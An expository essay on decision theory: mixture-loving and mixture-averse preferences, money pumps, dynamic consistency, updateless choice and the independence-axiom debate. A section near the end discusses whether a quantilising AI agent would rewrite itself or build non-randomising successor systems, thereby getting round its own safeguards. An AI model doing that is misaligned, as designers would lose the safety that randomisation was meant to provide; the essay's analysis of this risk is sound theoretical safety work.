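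For example, if Colin shows heads a third of the time, heads and tails are each worth about $0.44 to Rose. A fair coin toss between them is worth only $0.33.

Crawford finds it startling that any difference between the two prizes, however small, matters. The equilibrium with equal prizes exists only because neither player can affect the distribution of payoffs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium of that kind only if each payoff appears equally often in every row and every column of its table, which is very rare.

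The problem is serious if many people dislike mixtures. Crawford reports that in an experiment by Coombs and Huang, 45 per cent of observations were inconsistent with linear indifference curves. Of these, 59 per cent suggested a liking for mixtures and 41 per cent a dislike. Later experiments found a roughly equal split. On this evidence, a theory of games that assumes quasi-concavity excludes many real players.

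### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford solves this by separating what a player does from what the opponent expects. Rose may know for certain that she will show tails while Colin remains unsure. In what Crawford calls an equilibrium in beliefs, neither player has to randomise, and each player's belief about the other is a probability distribution over the other's best replies.

With Bob's preferences on both sides, Rose believes that Colin will show heads with probability 1/3, and he believes that she will do so with probability of about 0.13. Heads and tails are then equally good for each of them. (If both cared only about expected money, both probabilities would be 1/5.)

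Every finite game between players with continuous preferences has an equilibrium in beliefs. Crawford proves this by replacing each set of strategies at least as good as a given level with the smallest convex set that contains it. This makes the players' preferences quasi-concave, so the altered game has a Nash equilibrium. Each strategy in that equilibrium is an average of the player's best replies in the original game, so it can serve as the other player's belief. If the original preferences are quasi-concave, the sets of best replies are already convex, and the two kinds of equilibrium coincide.

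This restores the existence of equilibrium but does not explain where a belief such as 0.13 comes from. Nothing in Rose's preferences makes her show heads with that probability, and Crawford accepts that his theory does not determine which best reply she picks. If she usually shows tails and Colin learns this, his belief will no longer be correct. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) addresses part of the problem. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger had worked out what expected-utility maximisers need to know about each other for their beliefs to form an equilibrium, and the paper extends their result to a large class of other preferences. It explains when given beliefs are in equilibrium, but not how players arrive at them.

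Players' attitudes to mixing also affect how their equilibrium odds respond to changes in payoffs. Suppose Rose's prize for two heads rises from $4 to $5, and a third party pays the extra dollar. Under expected utility, this changes how often Colin shows heads but not how often Rose does, because her odds must keep Colin indifferent and his stakes are the same. Crawford finds that the same is true in an equilibrium in beliefs between two mixture-averse players. Strictly mixture-loving players need not be indifferent between their pure strategies, so both players' odds can change. The odds can also move in a different direction than expected utility predicts, even when the comparison is with an expected-utility maximiser who has the same local utility.

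## Can such an agent be exploited or change its mind?

Someone can exploit a mixture-loving agent that judges each new choice as if its past had never happened. The agent can protect itself by sticking to the plan that was best at the start, but its choices then depend on events that could have happened but didn't.

### Tossing again

The agent with V(p) = √(p(1−p)), where p is the chance of X and 1−p is the chance of Y, assigns 0 to getting either outcome for certain and 0.5 to a fair coin toss between them. If it has X, it would therefore rather toss. Once the coin has landed, it has X or Y for certain and would rather toss again, so if tosses are free, it never keeps a result.

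Now suppose each toss costs 0.1, and the agent values a lottery at √(p(1−p)) minus its expected total payments.

1. The agent starts with X, worth 0. A toss for 0.1 is worth 0.4, so it pays.
2. The coin lands. The agent has X or Y for certain and has paid 0.1, so its position is worth −0.1. A second toss would bring its payments to 0.2 and be worth 0.3, so it pays again.
3. Every further toss looks like a gain of 0.4 when the agent buys it and turns into a loss of 0.1 when the coin lands.

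After ten tosses the agent has paid 1 and holds either X or Y, neither of which is better than the X it began with. This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off than refusing them all would have. Any fee below 0.5 would work.

This agent never looks ahead. The textbook chapter *Risk* calls such an agent myopic and contrasts it with a sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices and takes them into account. If a sophisticated agent knows that it will get exactly ten offers, it reasons backwards from the last. It will accept the tenth offer whatever has happened before, so paying for an earlier toss would waste 0.1. It therefore declines the first nine offers and pays only for the tenth.

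Foresight does not always prevent a loss, though. Suppose the agent gets one free toss and knows that someone will then offer a second toss for 0.1. Tossing once and keeping the result would be worth 0.5, but the agent knows it will pay for the second toss, so it can expect only 0.4. Elliott Thornley discusses such losses in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, a recent essay that argues for dropping the axiom. He writes that sophisticated choosers who violate independence sometimes fall for money pumps as usually defined, meaning that they pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew what choices were coming.

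### Which preferences are vulnerable?

*"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory* (Green, 1987) identifies which preferences over money allow such exploitation. In Green's model, an outsider knows the agent's preferences, can let a lottery unfold in stages, and can offer to replace whatever remains of it at each stage. The agent accepts any replacement that is at least as good as what it has. The agent's value function V is continuous and rises with better chances of more money.

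If the agent starts with a sure sum, the outsider can lead it to something plainly worse exactly when V ranks some mixture above both its parts, so mixture-loving agents are the vulnerable ones. One example is the agent that made the Allais choices in the section on risk aversion, which values a lottery at the lower of two expected utilities. It values a 50 per cent chance of $5 million and a 71 per cent chance of $1 million at 0.71 each, but a coin flip between them at 0.73. If both utility functions rise in a straight line from $0 to $1 million, it values a sure $710,000 at 0.71 and a sure $730,000 at 0.73.

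1. The agent has $730,000. The outsider offers the coin flip between the two lotteries in exchange, and the agent accepts, since they are equally good.
2. The coin lands, and the agent now has one of the two lotteries, worth 0.71.
3. Whichever lottery it is, the outsider offers $710,000 for it, and the agent accepts again.

The agent has lost $20,000 for certain.

An agent that never ranks a mixture above both its parts cannot be led through a series of trades to a certain loss. If it swaps a sure sum for a lottery with several stages, at least one possible result of the first stage must be at least as good to it as that sum. The same is true of whatever an outsider offers in place of that result, and of every later trade, so the agent always has some chance of finishing with at least the original sum.

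This protection disappears if the agent starts with a lottery. Mixture-averse Bob, who values money linearly and squares probabilities, owns a ticket that gives him an equal chance of $25 or a coin flip between $0 and $100. He values the ticket at $18.75.

1. The outsider offers, for a fee of $6, to replace the coin flip with a sure $25. Bob would then have $19 for certain, so he accepts.
2. If the ticket leads to the replaced part, the outsider offers the coin flip back in exchange for the $25. Bob finds the two equally good and accepts.

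Bob has his original ticket again and is $6 poorer. Green proves that every agent that violates independence can be made to lose money this way from some starting lottery, if the outsider can observe how the lottery turns out. He concludes that the argument against liking mixtures is strong, but that the argument for full independence is more qualified, because an agent may never own the lottery that makes the exploitation possible.

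This result is close to the worst possible one for concave value functions, because it counts against the feature that makes them interesting but not against convex value functions. However, both pumps assume that the agent judges what remains of the lottery by V alone, as though it had never faced the rest.

### Hammond's argument

An argument that Peter Hammond published in 1988 makes that assumption explicit. It combines two conditions. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to carry out the plan it judged best before the uncertainty resolved. Consequentialism, which here has nothing to do with the ethical theory of that name, requires the agent to consider only what can still happen. Together they imply independence:

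1. Suppose an agent violates independence. It prefers A to B, but it prefers the mixture pB + (1−p)C to pA + (1−p)C.
2. With probability 1−p the agent will get C, and otherwise it will choose between A and B. Beforehand, its best plan is to choose B.
3. Suppose it does not get C. By consequentialism, it now chooses as if C had never been possible, and it takes A.
4. It has abandoned its plan, so it is not dynamically consistent.

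A further assumption is that the agent judges plans by their final probabilities. *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) studies what happens without it. An agent can replace each later lottery with the sure amount it finds equally good, then evaluate the first stage. Such an agent will keep to its plans, but it will find a coin toss between two equally good lotteries exactly as good as either one, so it no longer prefers to toss the coin.

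Dekel and colleagues also note that economists disagreed widely about what dynamic consistency requires. Hammond concluded that only expected utility satisfies it, as did Edi Karni and Zvi Safra. Faruk Gul and Outi Lantto concluded that it requires betweenness, and Green that it requires a mixture to be no better than the best lottery in it. Mark Machina found that it doesn't restrict preferences. They reached different conclusions because they made different assumptions, and only Machina's conclusion allows an agent to prefer a mixture to each of the lotteries in it.

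### The mother who refuses to toss again

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects consequentialism. His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. She tosses, and Abbie wins. Ben then points out that his mother preferred a coin toss to giving Abbie the treat, so by her own preferences she should toss again. She refuses because Ben has already had his chance.

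The mother has not changed her mind. She wanted both children to have a fair chance, and Ben's half of that chance was real even though he lost. To express this, let p be the probability of the branch the agent has reached, and let C be what it would have got otherwise. The agent then judges a remaining lottery L by

V(pL + (1−p)C),

the value of the whole lottery from the start, including the part that did not happen.

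Suppose the agent with the half-circle value function tosses a fair coin to decide between X and Y, and gets X. If it keeps X, the whole lottery, counted from before the toss, is still a fair coin, with a value of 0.5. If it tosses again but would have kept Y, the overall chance of X falls to 25 per cent and the value falls to about 0.43, so the agent refuses a second toss even when it is free. Planning to toss again after either result would leave the chance of X at one half, so even the smallest fee would make that plan worse than tossing once, and the agent would not adopt it at the start.

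The rule also prevents Green's outsider from exploiting the agent. Suppose the coin has given the Allais agent the 50 per cent chance of $5 million, and the agent would have kept the 71 per cent chance of $1 million had the coin landed the other way. Selling the $5 million chance for $710,000 would lower the value of the whole lottery from 0.73 to 0.71, so the agent declines. Rose, the mixture-loving player from the previous section, can likewise accept the result of her own coin toss without anything to bind her to it.

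Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) derives the same behaviour differently. His resolute chooser evaluates every possible course of events at the start, picks the best plan, and carries it out without re-evaluating it at each step. *On The Independence Axiom* compares this to keeping a commitment that has become burdensome but was worth making.

Thornley summarises a dilemma that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson raises against resolute choice. If the agent would now prefer to depart from the plan, following it means acting against its own preferences, which seems irrational. If its preferences have changed to suit the plan, it no longer has the preferences that needed defending.

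The essay replies that a preference about the whole course of events can stay the same throughout, so the agent neither acts against it nor changes it. This seems right for the mother, who never preferred a second toss to respecting the first. She seems to have done so only when her preferences are described without the first toss. A drawback of the reply is that if V ranks whole courses of events, we cannot work out from V how the agent ranks its current options without also knowing its history. In the experiments on mixing, choices between lotteries were interpreted without any such history.

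### What remembering costs

Garrabrant's couple show what following such a plan involves. Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, and the couple choose Atlanta as their fallback, though they would have chosen Boston if California had never been possible. The job falls through, and someone offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. An agent that considered only the remaining options would pay. The couple refuse, because Bob's earlier chance of California still counts in Alice's favour.

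Garrabrant extends this to a case where the couple accepted the job without discussing a fallback and the money for it disappeared overnight. He thinks they might still go to Atlanta, because they would have chosen it if they had considered that possibility in advance. Researchers in agent foundations call such behaviour updateless. The agent follows the policy that was best before it observed anything, and continues to give weight to possibilities its observations have ruled out.

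This protects the couple from the penny trade, but it makes their decision depend on facts about the past that may be hard to establish. With the utilities used earlier, Boston is the better fallback if the chance of the job was below about 8 per cent, and Atlanta is better if it was higher. Two couples with the same wishes and the same two options should move to different cities if one had a 5 per cent chance of a job and the other had a 10 per cent chance. If Alice and Bob disagree about how likely the offer was, they can't settle where to live by looking at their present situation.

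The agent also has to decide where its history begins. A coin toss would raise the value from 0 to 0.5 if the agent has X because X was always certain, but would lower the value if it has X because of an earlier toss. Most things people have are partly the result of chance, and one can nearly always start the history earlier. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* objects that resolute choice adds a special time at which the agent fixes its strategy, which works in toy examples that begin when the game begins but less well elsewhere. Harsanyi's "biological lottery" raised the same question of whether a draw before anyone's birth still counts.

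Finally, the agent must know what it would have done in the branches that did not happen. Most of the literature uses what Wakker calls "committed" updating, which assumes a fixed choice in those branches. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* proposes "strategic" updating, an alternative that also preserves dynamic consistency. The problem is sharper in games, where the usual method, backward induction, works out the last move first and judges it only by what can follow. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which Machina's approach conflicts with this method, because a player's last move can depend on risks the player has already faced.

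An expected-utility maximiser avoids these difficulties because its V is linear. V(pL + (1−p)C) equals pV(L) plus a number that does not depend on L, so C does not affect how the agent ranks its remaining options. It can forget outcomes that might have happened and still carry out its original plan. This convenience is a better argument for independence than the money pump, which works only against agents that forget those outcomes when they should take them into account.

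### How to update a set of utility functions

Diffractor gives a rule for this kind of remembering when the value function is a worst case over a set of utility functions. Suppose the agent has reached a point that had probability q. For each function u in the set, let k(u) be the contribution of all the other branches to the expected value of u, given what the agent does in them. The rule replaces each u by

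q·u + k(u)

and then takes the worst case over the new set. A function that does well in other branches receives a large constant, which makes it less likely to be the worst.

Let (a, b) be an outcome worth a under u₁ and b under u₂, and let the agent judge a plan by the lower of its two expected utilities. A fair coin is tossed. Heads gives (1, 0), while tails lets the agent choose (1, 0), (0, 1) or any lottery between them. Suppose the coin lands tails.

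The rule turns u₁ into 0.5u₁ + 0.5, because the value of u₁ on heads would have been 1. It turns u₂ into 0.5u₂, because the value of u₂ on heads would have been 0. The new functions give the following values.

| Choice after tails | Under u₁, with heads included | Under u₂, with heads included | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin between them | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
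| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent picks (0, 1) and secures 0.5. If it ignored the heads branch and applied its original functions to what remained, each option would be worth 0 and a fair coin flip between them would be worth 0.5, so it would randomise. Across both branches, randomising secures only 0.25.

The other branch's influence on the choice depends on its probability. If heads had a 10 per cent chance, the agent would choose (0, 1) with probability 5/9 after tails, since heads would contribute only a small amount to expected u₁. If heads had a 50 per cent chance or more, the agent would choose (0, 1) for certain.

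Diffractor's dynamic-consistency theorem covers any environment, any history and any behaviour in the other branches. If the agent maximises the updated function from some point on, the whole policy is at least as good, by the original function, as it would be if the agent maximised any other infrafunction from that point. The reason is simple:

1. Take any way of continuing. Its expected value under q·u + k(u) is the expected value under u of the whole policy, including the other branches.
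2. The worst case over the updated functions is therefore the original value of the whole policy.
3. A continuation that maximises the first also maximises the second.

This is Machina's rule, written for a set of utility functions. The three-step argument does not depend on concavity, because any agent that judges a continuation by the value of the whole plan will agree with its plan. Diffractor adds that the update produces another set of utility functions, also evaluated by its worst case, so the agent remains the same type, at least formally, after every observation.

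### Would the agent rewrite itself?

Diffractor's larger purpose was to address a problem for designers who might want an artificial agent to randomise, for example by quantilising. An expected-utility maximiser that can change its own program has a reason to remove any randomness that sometimes makes it take a worse option. Diffractor presents infrafunctions as a solution, since the mixture itself can be the best choice for a concave V, and the theorem shows that switching to another goal would not improve on the updated function.

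One commenter objected that keeping the same goal is neither necessary for stability under self-modification nor closely related to it. The danger is that the agent will get round its own safeguards, most obviously by building another system. Difficult tasks often call for new optimisation procedures, and by default these will not randomise as their maker does. The commenter added that if the assumed limit on errors in the recorded utility holds, an ordinary quantiliser is already safe, because any plan that builds a harmful maximiser must be very unlikely under the trusted distribution. Safety therefore comes mostly from the assumed limit, and the theorem does not explain how to get one.

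A second commenter defended the theorem's aim but found a related problem. A trusted distribution based on human behaviour would include actions that build other agents. If people were equally likely to build a randomising agent or a maximising one, it is hard to see why a quantiliser would favour building the randomising one.

The worked example supports the objection. After tails, if all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the updated agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser for u₂, because u₁ already has 0.5 from heads and u₂ can add at most 0.5. It would lose nothing by rewriting itself as one, and it has no further reason to randomise. The update keeps the agent to its original plan, but following that plan may mean that it stops hedging. The theorem also guarantees only that no other goal does better, so the agent may be indifferent between keeping its design and changing it, and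 then it has no reason to resist the change.

The theorem does rule out one cause of instability, because a hedging agent that understands its situation and updates correctly will never discover that it could have done better, by its own original standard, by maximising some other function. The first commenter also suggested a way to extend this to agents that the hedging agent builds. If the set of utility functions allows for their actions being bad in the same way as the agent's own, the worst-case calculation that makes the agent randomise also gives it a reason to build agents that randomise. But the designer would have to include that possibility in the set, since the update does not create it.

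The theorem also assumes that the environment responds to what the agent does, not to how it is built. It therefore doesn't cover predictors that reward agents for their design. In the thought experiment known as Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor puts money in one box only if it predicts that you will leave a second box behind.

### The recent debate about independence

*On The Independence Axiom* compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before some of them found consistent geometries without it. The essay accepts Hammond's derivation but denies that it settles the matter. Independence is sufficient but not necessary to avoid exploitation, because an agent that keeps to its plans can avoid it without the axiom. Several commenters agreed, and the examples above support this, but the commenters disagreed about whether there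 is any good reason to keep to plans in this way instead of satisfying the axiom.

One commenter's objection to giving up consequentialism applies only to agents whose present preferences ignore what might have happened, so it does not apply to the mother, whose preferences take this into account. The commenter argued that giving up consequentialism means choosing an option that satisfies your preferences less well than another you have now. Falling for a money pump has the same fault, the commenter added, so it would be strange to insist on avoiding one and not the other.

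The essay's main positive example is ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. It evaluates gambles by how fast a person's wealth would grow over time instead of averaging over possible outcomes. According to the essay, the right measure is the logarithm of wealth if gains and losses multiply wealth, and wealth itself if they add to it. Changing the component that two gambles have in common could therefore change which one is better, which would violate independence.

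Critics in the discussion were not convinced. For gambles that multiply wealth, maximising long-run growth means maximising expected log wealth, which obeys independence. One commenter argued that the same agent would also treat small additive bets almost as if only their average payoff mattered, so no second measure is needed. The essay's author replied that the two prescriptions differ for additive gambles and for less familiar kinds of growth. Another critic suspected that the theory violates completeness instead, because no single measure covers gambles of different kinds. Another objection was that agents who obey independence also keep to their plans, so an example has to show that maximising long-run growth and evaluating afresh lead to different choices. The coin toss and the couple show this more clearly than ergodicity economics does.

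The participants also disagreed about what counts as an outcome. Thornley suggested that people who make the Allais choices may expect to be especially disappointed if they miss a prize that was almost certain. Getting nothing with that disappointment would then be a different outcome from getting nothing without it, so their choices need not violate independence. The author answered that an axiom can't serve as a standard of rationality if one can always rescue it in this way.

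*Risk* defends redescription by arguing that the outcomes should include everything the agent cares about. It also notes that feelings cannot explain every case. A person near death may make the Allais choices with money that will go to their children, who will never learn of the gamble. In that case, the outcome can include the fact that the person took a risk when a safe option was available.

The same method works for the mother. Suppose we find the outcome "Abbie gets the treat after losing or winning nothing by favour" too vague, and replace it with two outcomes, a treat awarded by a single fair toss, worth 1, and a treat awarded in any other way, worth 0. An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities tosses once and stops, exactly as Machina's mother does, and she too needs to remember how Abbie came to get the treat. In the mother's case, the choice between a nonlinear V and a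 richer list of outcomes is therefore largely a choice of notation. The couple's preferences are harder to describe this way because, as an earlier section showed, the outcomes would have to include the size of the chance that Bob lost.

The essay's last argument is that researchers on updateless decision theory had separately come to doubt the independence axiom. Garrabrant had observed in 2022 that the usual derivations of utility functions assume updating, meaning that an agent stops caring about possibilities it has ruled out. But one commenter pointed out that an updateless agent can have an ordinary utility function and obey independence when it chooses between whole policies, and only appears to violate the axiom if one looks at a single decision by itself. An agent can therefore be updateless without having a concave value function, though an agent that likes mixtures needs something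 like updatelessness to avoid the money pumps.

Steven Byrnes asked whether AI agents that follow independence should be expected to gain control of more resources over time in a free market with many agents that decide in different ways. This test would not need an outsider who knows everyone's preferences. One reply was that the answer depends on how one measures success. Agents that maximise expected resources will do well if the measure is expected resources, and a different measure will favour agents that maximise something else.
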